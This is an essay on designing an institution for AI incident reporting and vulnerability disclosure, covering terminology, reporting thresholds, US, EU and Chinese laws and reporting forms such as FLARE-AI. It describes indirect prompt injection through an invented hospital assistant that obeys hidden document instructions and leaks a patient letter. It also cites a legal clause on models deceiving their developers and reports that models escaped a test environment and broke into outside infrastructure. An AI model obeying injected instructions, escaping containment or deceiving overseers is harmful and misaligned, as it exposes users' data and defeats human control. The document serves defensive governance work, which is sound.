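# Designing an institution for AI incident reporting and vulnerability disclosure

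## What the institution is for and the terms it uses

An institution for AI incident reporting and vulnerability disclosure would connect the companies that make AI models, the organisations that build those models into products and services, and the people who use or are affected by them. It would take in reports of failures, pass each one to whoever can act on it, keep a lasting record, and check that fixes have worked. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine already have similar reporting systems. Software security has its own, and most proposals for AI borrow from it.

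The case for such a body is that information about an AI failure and the ability to act on it are split among three parties. The developer, the organisation that trains and supplies an AI model, can change the model. The deployer, an organisation that puts the model into a product or service for its own use or for customers, holds the logs of what the system did. The user, which here includes anyone the deployed system directly affects, sees the harm. None of them sees the whole failure, and the first to notice it may well be the least able to do anything about it.

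In this invented case, a hospital offers its patients an assistant that books and moves appointments. A software firm supplies the assistant, which runs on a model from another company, the developer. The hospital and the software firm are both deployers. The assistant reads a document that contains hidden instructions, follows them, and shows a patient a letter addressed to somebody else. The patient knows that the letter belongs to another person, but probably does not know that any outside company is involved. The hospital can find out whose letter it was and where the document came from. The software firm has the logs and knows which files it allowed the assistant to open. The developer knows how readily its model obeys instructions in documents and which other customers use the model, but it cannot tell that this letter went to the wrong person. The person the letter was addressed to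 does not know about the incident until someone tells them.

It is not obvious where the fault lies. In this technique, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker who does not control an AI system steers it by putting instructions into material it will read during a task. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts from universities and industry, observes that every component of such a system may perform as expected while the weakness arises from their interaction. The hospital's assistant fits that description rather well. The model followed instructions in a document, the software firm let the assistant open other patients' letters, and the hospital let it read the document when nobody had screened it. Changing any of these might have prevented the disclosure, and each organisation could claim with some justification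 that its own part was working normally.

Older industries provide evidence that reports from several parties give a fuller picture than reports from one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine such industries and cites a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic service staff filed 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that someone else had filed. Wei and Heim infer that knowledge of AI failures is similarly scattered, but they do not show this directly.

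### Four functions and two questions of design

The hospital could telephone the software firm, and the firm could write to the developer. That might fix the problem in this one assistant, but it would not alert the other clinics that use the same product, or the other firms that run products on the same model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI failures and concluded that the organisations which receive a report do not share it by default, so whoever found the problem must notify each affected company separately. Companies also have little reason to disclose failures voluntarily. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2020) explains that the organisation that discloses a failure suffers the harm, mainly to its reputation, while everyone who learns from the disclosure benefits.

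The institution's most basic function is therefore to connect the parties. In the hospital case, a single report from the patient or the hospital would reach the software firm and the developer, and then anyone else running a product with the same weakness. The developer has a list of its customers, so it is better placed than the hospital to work out who those others are.

The institution would also keep a catalogue of incidents, recording what happened, to whom, and with which system. It would keep a separate register of vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that persist until someone removes them. Entries in the two would not match one to one, because a single weakness may contribute to many incidents or none, and a single incident may involve two or three weaknesses in products from different companies. With only the catalogue, the institution could not record a weakness until it had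 contributed to an incident.

Model verification, the remaining function, can mean checking that a model is the one its supplier names, that it behaves as the supplier claims, or that a reported flaw has been fixed. If the developer announces a repair, for example, the hospital cannot easily tell from outside whether its assistant now runs on the repaired model, or whether the repair stops hidden instructions in general or only the wording the developer tested.

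These functions could be split among several organisations. Brundage and colleagues thought that the neutral party which collects and anonymises private reports need not be the organisation that runs the database. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form, to link the existing networks rather than compete with them. One advantage of splitting the work is that a company might cooperate with an organisation that passes on reports but refuse one that verifies them. Verification may require access to models that developers guard closely, whereas passing on a report requires little more than trust and the right contacts. The disadvantage is that in a loose network nobody has the duty to notice that a report has got stuck.

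All four functions raise two design questions. The first is whether the institution may only ask for a report, or may also demand it, order a repair and publish over a company's objection. The answer depends partly on whether the institution exists to learn from failures or to hold companies to account. The second is what the parties must share. The software firm's logs contain patients' details, the developer's files contain trade secrets, and an exact description of the hidden instructions would let others repeat the attack until someone has fixed the weakness. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attack that depends on compulsory reporting, in which someone provokes an incident in a system solely so that the resulting report will reveal confidential information.

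### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards, near misses and incidents

*Flaw* is the broadest of five terms that recur in this subject. It means any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or similar policy. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A *hazard* is a condition that may lead to harm, with or without an attacker. An *incident* is an event in which harm, loss or a policy breach has occurred, and a *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Each invented example below is labelled with the most specific term that fits.

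| Example | Term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A recruitment assistant went live this morning with a setting that keeps applicants' CVs for sixty days. The agency's privacy policy allows thirty. | Flaw | The setting will allow a breach of policy, but no breach has happened yet. |
| A researcher shows that invisible text on a web page can make a shopping assistant reveal a customer's address. She finds no sign that anyone has used the trick. | Vulnerability | An attacker could exploit the weakness. |
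| A model that summarises medicine leaflets sometimes drops the word "not" from long sentences. | Hazard | Harm may follow although nobody intends it. |
| The leaflet model drops the word from a dosage warning, and a pharmacist notices before the customer leaves the shop. | Near miss | Something went wrong, and luck or care prevented the harm. |
| A seller hides text on a product page, and the shopping assistant sends a customer's address to a stranger. | Incident | The customer has lost control of private information. |

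The terms divide mainly into conditions and events. Wei and Heim arrange them as a life cycle, in which a hazard that meets an outside environment becomes a "situation", which may then produce an event, either a near miss or a harm. In the table, the leaflet model goes through this cycle as far as the near miss. The distinction matters for the institution's records because a condition can be present in thousands of copies of a product at once, while an event happens at a particular time and place.

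Sources define these terms differently. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They count near misses as incidents, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition, which Pustozerova and colleagues cite, requires actual harm. Longpre and colleagues define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they give is that safety engineers use the first term and security specialists use the second. The *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, a 2024 U.S. House of Representatives bill that never became law, would have defined security vulnerabilities to include weaknesses that someone might trigger by accident.

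Most of these differences are only in labels, but one definition would change which reports are accepted. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety hazard as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The developer states that scope in the model card, a document that describes the model's purpose and limits, and one of the paper's sample entries puts prompt injection out of scope altogether. Under its proposal, developers would close reports that fall outside the declared scope as invalid. A developer could therefore dismiss the hospital's report by citing its own model card, unless the reporter took the dispute to the independent panel that the paper also proposes. Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw avoids this problem because it counts breaches of implicit as well as explicit policies. It would cover one patient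 reading another's letters even if no model card prohibited it.

### How software security handles the same task

Software companies met much the same problem long before AI companies did. A large supplier typically keeps a response team that receives reports of flaws in its products. The team sorts the reports by validity, severity and urgency, which is called *triage*, and then arranges fixes. If a flaw affects several suppliers, the finder can turn to a *coordinator*, a neutral party that passes the report to everyone affected and manages the timing of publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University is a well-known example. The parties observe an *embargo*, keeping the flaw from the public until an agreed date so that suppliers have time to develop, test and distribute a fix. Security specialists call the whole procedure *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Those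 who can fix the flaw learn of it before the public, which is told once a fix exists or the agreed time has run out.

A publicly known weakness in software normally has a *CVE identifier* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a standard number that suppliers, researchers and customers all use for that weakness. As Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat explain, organisations designated as naming authorities assign the numbers. A software project may contest an assignment, and the CVE programme can reject the entry. The number often comes with a severity score and a code for the type of weakness. Scanning tools can then match an organisation's systems against the published list and rank the urgent cases first, without anyone having to study each flaw.

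An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) serves one sector of the economy, such as banking or electricity. Its members face the same attackers and exchange warnings about current threats. A response team, by contrast, is responsible for one company's products, and a coordinator handles one report at a time.

Some of this already works for AI. Pustozerova and colleagues list four weaknesses with CVE identifiers in AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision). These include EchoLeak, which concerned an agent's data, and a weakness involving the tools available to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The existing system can therefore cover prompt injection of the kind in the hospital case.

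Other AI failures don't fit the concept of a software vulnerability well. A weakness in ordinary software is present from the time the code is written, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out, but a model's output may come to count as harmful only years after release, as expectations change, and may offend in one society and not in another. These failures are also harder to prove, because anyone can rerun a working exploit, but a claim that a model is biased needs a sample large and fair enough to rule out chance. For such cases, Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a parallel scheme: a central, neutral body would track safety hazards and give them numbers similar to CVE identifiers.

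Security and safety reporting also differ in whom they expect to be harmed. Security reporting, according to Pustozerova and colleagues, assumes an attacker and a victim, where the victim is the system's operator. Safety reporting deals with injuries the system may cause to people outside it. The hospital case involves both, because an attacker exploited a weakness and a patient was injured. This counts against two entirely separate schemes, since the person filing a report can hardly know which one the failure belongs to. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend parallel structures but concede that the two kinds of report may need to share fields so that the developer can sort them on arrival.

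### From the call of 2020 to the bills of 2026

The idea of borrowing from these arrangements is at least six years old. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage and colleagues, recommended that developers share more about their failures, including through common channels. It said a scheme for non-public cases would need a trusted third party bound by non-disclosure agreements, a process for removing names, a secure online database, publicity, and researchers who look for patterns in the reports. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, had already started an AI Incident Database, which volunteers and contractors filled by hand from public sources. That database and its successors have remained somewhat marginal. Wei and Heim judge that such independent databases lack support from industry and government, and often lack the information needed to learn from a case.

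In September 2024, Deborah Ross introduced the U.S. House of Representatives bill already mentioned, together with Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have incorporated AI vulnerabilities into the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue of software weaknesses. NIST would also have convened companies, academics and civil society groups to consider whether voluntary tracking of substantial AI incidents was worth the cost, and reported to Congress within three years. The bill gave NIST no new enforcement powers. A committee approved it by voice vote five days after its introduction, the last action listed in Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024). A companion measure on the processing of AI security and safety incidents, listed in LegiScan's *US HB9737* (2024),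 went to a cybersecurity subcommittee, and Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis had their own bill. Congress enacted none of the three bills.

In 2025 researchers shifted attention from incidents to flaws, meaning problems that outsiders can find before anyone is harmed. Longpre and others argued that year for better disclosure channels, with a coordination centre to relay reports between developers. The federal government took a narrower approach. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 (copied in plain text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) recommends, under the heading "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response", that NIST help bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams and that the cybersecurity agency CISA revise its response playbooks. It also recommends an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, under the Department of Homeland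 Security. Wei and Heim read the incident-response recommendation as mostly about security incidents, with little bearing on safety or people's rights. A hospital might well learn of a new injection technique through the proposed ISAC, but a patient who saw the wrong letter would have no obvious place in it.

That ISAC would be the first to serve a technology rather than a sector. CISA official Nick Andersen later told reporters that agencies were still circulating a draft memo and that there was no timeline, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Congress has meanwhile returned to the subject with two bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which Ross introduced on June 18, would have NIST develop a programme for voluntary reporting of AI flaws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026),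 which followed a week later, would require certain model developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

Specialists appear to want something like this. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*. The group ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among possible priorities for AI security. Four of the researchers have declared ties to companies that sell security or monitoring services for AI. These ties matter more for the paper's recommendations about audits and testing than for incident sharing, but the sample is small and consists of people already concerned with the field.

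It is unclear whether any single body already performs all four functions. Of the 12 channels that Longpre and colleagues compared, two, Mozilla's 0DIN programme and the OECD's incident monitor, accept both vulnerabilities and incidents for any company's system and have some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, which nominally comes close to three of the functions. The comparison did not cover model verification. The American plan of 2025 keeps that function separate, since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, evaluates frontier models, while the new ISAC under Homeland Security would handle the sharing of threat information.

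## Deciding what must be reported and how soon

The institution can only record, check and pass on what somebody reports to it, so its designers have to decide early which events call for a report. If they set the threshold too high, the hospital will never report a single misdirected letter. If they set it too low, the hospital's report will sit in a queue behind complaints about slow replies and bad grammar. The designers also have to choose a deadline. The two choices affect each other, because a manager with a day or two to report needs a rule they can understand without a lawyer.

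### Four ways to draw the line

Designers can base a reporting threshold on an event's outcome, the system's behavior, a breach of procedure, or a list of reportable events, or they can invite reports of anything that seems relevant. Wei and Heim describe these approaches and think it is unclear which suits AI.

An outcome-based rule requires a report when harm occurs, such as a death, an injury or a financial loss. It suits legal duties, since a company can hardly claim not to have noticed a death. Its main drawback is that what people report depends on luck. Suppose the hidden instructions had made the hospital's assistant open the patient's own letter instead of a stranger's. The weakness would be the same, but with no harm there would be nothing to report. Even showing the patient a stranger's letter would be reportable only if the rule covered breaches of privacy, not just death and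 injury.

A rule based on behaviour concerns only what the system did, regardless of harm. It might require a report whenever an assistant obeys instructions in a document that it was only supposed to read. That covers both versions of the hospital's case, along with near misses generally. But the patient saw a letter, not an instruction, so the software firm's logs are needed to establish that the rule applies. AI systems also misbehave often. According to the law firm Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions. Under European law, a malfunction must be reported only when it leads to serious harm. Without that condition, the supplier of a heavily used product could easily have to file a report every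 day.

If the rules list event types, the reporter only has to find the one that matches. A receptionist can recognise "an AI system showed personal data to the wrong person" without having to judge the cause. Airlines in the United States already have to report certain accidents and collisions to the aviation regulator. But a list can only cover failures its drafters have thought of. If they had never heard of hidden instructions, the hospital would report its case as an ordinary privacy breach, like a letter sent in the wrong envelope, and would leave out the detail that matters most to other clinics.

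Letting people report whatever they think relevant avoids these gaps. The patient would not need to know any definition, and a researcher could report the weakness before it had harmed anyone. But somebody must then sort the reports, and Wei and Heim warn that product complaints could overwhelm the channel. An open threshold also cannot be a legal duty, because it would be unfair to fine a company for not reporting something it did not think relevant.

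The hospital's case is a reason to have two thresholds, since no single one handles it well. Companies would face a narrow compulsory threshold, based on serious outcomes and a short list of events, and anyone could report under an open voluntary one. Wei and Heim also favour adding voluntary channels to compulsory ones. They argue that people may learn too little from compulsory reports alone, because severe events are rare and knowledge of lesser ones is scattered. Compulsory reporting does produce many reports, though. By one estimate they cite, device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's central database.

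### Evidence from hospitals, carmakers and data breaches

The case for requiring reports of more than serious harm is that serious harm is rare. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. A rule limited to major harm would have excluded nearly all of those reports. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

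These figures come from medicine, and the 82% is a share of reported events, not of everything that went wrong. Wei and Heim say their argument depends on AI failures following similar proportions, but they do not establish that they do. A harmless event is also most useful when it shares a cause with harmful ones, and an assistant may invent an appointment for entirely different reasons than it would leak a letter. The evidence therefore supports giving people a channel for reporting near misses, but it gives weaker support for a law requiring them to report every one. Most near-miss schemes are voluntary, and Wei and Heim find a consensus in the literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished for them.

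The wording of a reporting requirement also matters. The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required carmakers to hand over documents about safety defects without making clear which documents it meant. Wei and Heim recount that carmakers under investigation denied that defects existed, gave confusing and misleading answers to requests, and maintained that the problems were unrelated to safety. One of them later issued a voluntary recall over exactly the problems the agency had identified. An AI developer could make the same denials more plausibly, because people often disagree about whether an output is a fault.

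Kesari (2023), as reported by Wei and Heim, studied American state laws that require companies to disclose data breaches. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, presumably because a thief cannot read it, so companies did not disclose breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Kesari also found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices.

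Complaints fell even though wider disclosure tells more people that they have lost data, which gives them a reason to complain. This suggests that companies took better care once they could no longer hide a breach. Complaints are an indirect measure, though, and other things may have changed in the same states. If the deterrence explanation is right, the exact wording of a threshold affects how much harm occurs, and a designer should worry about exemptions at least as much as about the main definition.

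### What the laws require in late 2026

Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since joined them with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The governor signed amendments to the act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

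EU law imposes two separate reporting duties. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities that supervise the market. The Act uses "provider" for whoever puts the finished system on the market, so in the hospital's case the provider would be the software firm, not the model's developer. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident, as *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, an explainer in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, explains. The other duty falls on developers of the most capable general models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists their deadlines, which come from the code of practice that accompanies the Act.

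California and New York share a definition. Under the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), better known as SB 53, developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must report any "critical safety incident". Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
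- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons assistance, certain unsupervised conduct or escape from control;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

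China's rules of August 2023 require companies to report illegal content to the government, whether or not it has harmed anyone, and to give users a channel for reporting problems.

| Regime | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Provider of the high-risk system | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for providers under its exclusive supervision | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by member states |
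| EU duty on general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Developer of the model | AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | Fines imposed by the European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer of a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
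| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incident | Developer of a frontier model | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
| China, generative AI rules of 2023 | Illegal content | Provider of the AI service | Government | No fixed number of days | Under existing laws on cybersecurity and data |

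The hospital's letter falls far below the American thresholds. Even if a frontier model's weights are stolen, developers there have to report it only if someone dies or is injured, whereas the European timetable gives developers five days to report a serious breach of that kind. The deception clause is the only American trigger based on behaviour, and it applies before anyone is harmed. Both states require every frontier developer to report, but under these provisions they fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million.

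Both states also exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed. The exclusion is reasonable, because a developer should not have to answer for every product built on its model. But as with the encryption loophole, the company that owes the report is the first to judge whether the exclusion applies. That judgement is easiest to dispute in cases like the hospital's.

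Article 73 is closer in spirit to the hospital's case, but it is hard to tell whether it applies yet. Its original start date was August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law now in force, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and August 2, 2028 for those covered by existing product legislation. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* places the postponed requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading its date has not moved. But Pinsent Masons, writing before the EU adopted the final text, counted incident reporting among the rules to be delayed.

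The disagreement may matter little in practice. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have been postponed. A provider could therefore argue that it has nothing to report on until December 2027. The hospital's assistant would probably stay outside Article 73 for longer, if booking appointments counts as high-risk at all. According to Orrick, a system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only after a substantial modification, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

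The duty on general-purpose models does not depend on the high-risk rules. It had a serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. Under the American definition, a break-in that injures nobody counts only if the damage exceeds $1 billion or the model deceives its developer in the way described above.

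Companies have another complaint about the European definition. DLA Piper (2025) observes that many of its terms are undefined or vague, which makes it hard to build a compliance procedure. Industry has an interest in narrower terms, but the carmakers' conduct suggests that vague ones serve the public no better.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the Commission's draft guidance assumes an incident involves one system and one occurrence. Its example is fuel prices in Germany, which rose because pricing algorithms reacted to one another, although none had failed. The hospital's case raises a milder form of the same problem. A provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or found one reasonably likely. With three organisations involved, each may think the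 cause is more likely to lie with another.

### Whether safety and security incidents belong in one scheme

A threshold determines whether to report, but the reporter also needs to know what information to give, and safety and security specialists disagree about this. The OECD has drawn up a common reporting framework for AI incidents so that different organisations can describe them in the same terms. The framework is very broad, covering everything from human rights violations to injuries involving robots. Two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, are considering building on it. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* names alignment with the framework as an aim of the EU's approach.

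*When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI website that does not represent the organisation's official view, sets out the security community's objection. The framework covers the impact of an incident but omits what a security team needs to decide what to do next: how the attack works, how easily someone could repeat it, how many people know of it, and which other products contain the same component. A wide warning does little harm if attackers already know about a weakness, but an embargo is usually better when hardly anyone knows.

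The post uses facial recognition as an example. If a system fails to recognise people with certain features as human, it harms them without anyone intending it. People might also alter their features so that a home security camera using the same technology doesn't detect them. A description of the harm may be enough to start work on the unintended failure, but the response to deliberate evasion depends on how easy the trick is and how far it has spread.

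The same post concedes that the objection also applies in reverse. A person reporting a rights violation or an injury from a robot often has no attack to document, and a form that requires attack details will obscure what matters. Wei and Heim add that engineers can patch security flaws, whereas unsafe model behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove. They also consider sharing information about safety hazards critical to learning, while sharing the details of a vulnerability carries risks.

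The post offers two remedies. The framework could add extensions, extra fields that are compulsory for security incidents and include a classification of the vulnerability. Alternatively, organisations that use the framework could flag security incidents and handle them in a parallel process. The post leans towards extensions because they would preserve the existing international agreement on the framework. It argues that even separate processes must have a clear route from one to the other.

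The hospital's case favours extensions. At first the letter looks like a privacy mistake, and the hospital can fill in only the common fields. When the software firm discovers the hidden instructions, it can add the security fields to the same record. In a parallel process, somebody would have to notice the change, open a second file and make sure the patient's account went with it. The drawback of extensions is that one record would contain both facts that other clinics need immediately and details that could help an attacker, so the institution would have to control access field by field.

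### A short first notice and later amendments

The difference between New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one was among the most contentious points in the negotiations over the RAISE Act, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. A short deadline lets the recipient warn others while the warning is still useful, but leaves the company less time to find out what happened. Gazeta Prawna notes that this can require going through logs, inputs, recent updates and users' behaviour, together with other suppliers.

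Staged reporting removes much of this conflict. The company sends a notice soon after discovery, then corrects and completes it as the investigation proceeds. Wei and Heim think this may suit severe AI incidents, because officials can decide from the first notice whether they need to respond. The first notice can be short. The reporting forms in California and New York must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. Most of this takes an hour to write, although the reasons may take longer if the definition of a reportable incident is vague.

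When a reporting period starts matters as well as how long it lasts. California's 15 days start when the incident is discovered. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without this second trigger, a developer could delay the deadline by delaying its determination. Under Article 73, a provider could similarly delay finding the causal link that triggers the duty to report immediately, but it must still report within 15 days of learning of the incident.

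Early notices will sometimes be wrong. A company may report an attack that turns out to be a configuration error, or blame a model that had nothing to do with the failure. If the institution treated the first notice as an admission, companies would have good reason to delay it and have lawyers write it. The institution should therefore mark early notices as provisional and let reporters withdraw them.

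The regimes differ most over what happens after the first notice. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk are to send an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Article 73 lets a provider submit an incomplete report first but requires a complete one later. In California and New York, a developer that learns more "may file an amended report", but that wording doesn't oblige it to, so it could meet the deadline with a few lines and add nothing later.

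In the hospital's case, the information useful to others would all come in the amendments. On the first day the hospital could report the date, the name of the product and that a patient had seen somebody else's letter. A week later the software firm might find the hidden instructions in its logs, which would give other clinics something to look for. The developer might need longer to test whether its model obeys similar instructions in other products. If amendments were optional, the institution might have only the hospital's first notice, which does not mention hidden instructions.

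## Taking in reports from developers, deployers and users

A patient can describe what appeared on a screen, but the software firm can find the matching log only after someone tells it which conversation to look for. The intake system therefore has to accept reports from both and combine them in one record. It also has to be easy for users, whose reporting is usually voluntary in other industries, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A patient will probably give up on a tedious form that a compliance officer would finish because the law requires it.

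### What twelve existing channels ask for

Longpre and colleagues compared the forms for the 12 reporting channels in their survey, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the CERT Coordination Center, the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA and several incident databases. OpenAI's form, which it ran through the company Bugcrowd, had the fewest fields, at 7. The form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had the most, at 53. Many fields were optional. OpenAI's form required four, while CISA's required 18 to 20. Only three of the 12 channels let reporters stay anonymous.

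A long form may not collect what the recipient needs. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they must know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the location, because laws differ from place to place. Most forms had a field for the model's name and left the rest to free text, if they covered it at all. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, because this affects how urgent it is, but only the Google and CERT forms had a field for that.

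Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and fewer still knew of the coordinators. People who know which company to contact may not know which channel to use. OpenAI has separate channels for security incidents and for its security bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports. It also has a form for reporting content and, since March 2026, a separate bounty for safety problems. Someone who saw a stranger's address in a chatbot's answer could plausibly use at least three of these.

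### One form that branches

The institution could give developers, deployers and users separate forms. Companies with legal duties would then see the wording of the law that applies to them, and users would not see technical questions. But reporters would have to know which group they belong to, and the hospital is a deployer to its patients and a customer to the software firm. A researcher who finds a weakness in the assistant belongs to none of the groups. Separate forms also tend to produce records that do not match, so nobody notices when two describe the same event.

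FLARE-AI is a single form that branches according to the reporter's answers. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including AI developers, coordinators, incident databases, child safety groups and bug bounty platforms. Recipients wanted the form to ask many more questions than reporters wanted to answer. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and complained that some terms were ambiguous and some questions had no "unknown" option.

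The reporter starts by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which of four types the report falls into.

| | No malicious use likely | Malicious use possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | Real-world incident | Security incident |
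| **No harm yet** | Hazard | Vulnerability |

This spares reporters the disputed definitions of these terms, and the form shows them only the questions relevant to their type of report. Six fields are required: the reporter's identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. Reporters with more information can continue through as many as 30 fields, including steps for reproducing the problem. The form also has room for statistics on how often the problem occurs, which Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends for flaws in a model's outputs. An assistant that obeys hidden instructions once in a thousand attempts needs a different response from one that obeys them every time.

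Which fields to make compulsory is still an open question. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives the number of people harmed as an example of something a reporter may be unable to judge at first but could supply later. The European Commission's template leaves the definitive cause to the final report, but it includes fields for the product's EU database number and software version, which a provider can look up in a minute but a patient cannot. A sensible rule would be to require only what the person filling in the form can be expected to know, so the required fields should differ between a company and a member of the public even when both use the same form.

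The finished report is a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information and links it to related ones, such as a model to its developer. A recipient's software can read and sort the file without anyone retyping it, and FLARE-AI can convert it to the formats that several coordinators and databases use. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, so the reporter downloads the file and may send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and incident databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the report's contents, but the reporter decides. This control is reassuring for a nervous researcher, but a report that is never sent helps nobody. An institution that has to combine accounts from several parties would need to keep the reports itself.

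Reports of child sexual abuse material need a separate path because possessing the evidence can itself be a crime. A user who attached a screenshot might expose themselves and the recipient to prosecution. Of the 12 channels, only the AI Incident Database offered guidance on this. FLARE-AI stops the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. Child safety organisations had suggested going further by sending the evidence to a specialist body such as the Internet Watch Foundation and filing a second report, without the material, that names the model that produced it. The institution should probably adopt this approach, using a form that has fixed answers instead of free text and doesn't allow uploads. If it only turned the reporter away, the developer might never learn that its model had produced the material.

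### What nobody has measured about FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, speeds up triage or improves coordination. The trial sessions tested whether security researchers could use the form. The groups consulted did not include ordinary users, and most of the organisations were North American or European. FLARE-AI is voluntary and does not format reports for regulators, so a company would still have to meet its legal duties separately.

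When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) launched the system in July 2026, they described it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. They estimated that without it, a researcher might need a day or more to fill in the forms to tell a dozen organisations about a flaw. The system could save that time, but only if the recipients join. One connection is to the CERT Coordination Center's reporting platform, where experts review reports before deciding whether to alert other companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

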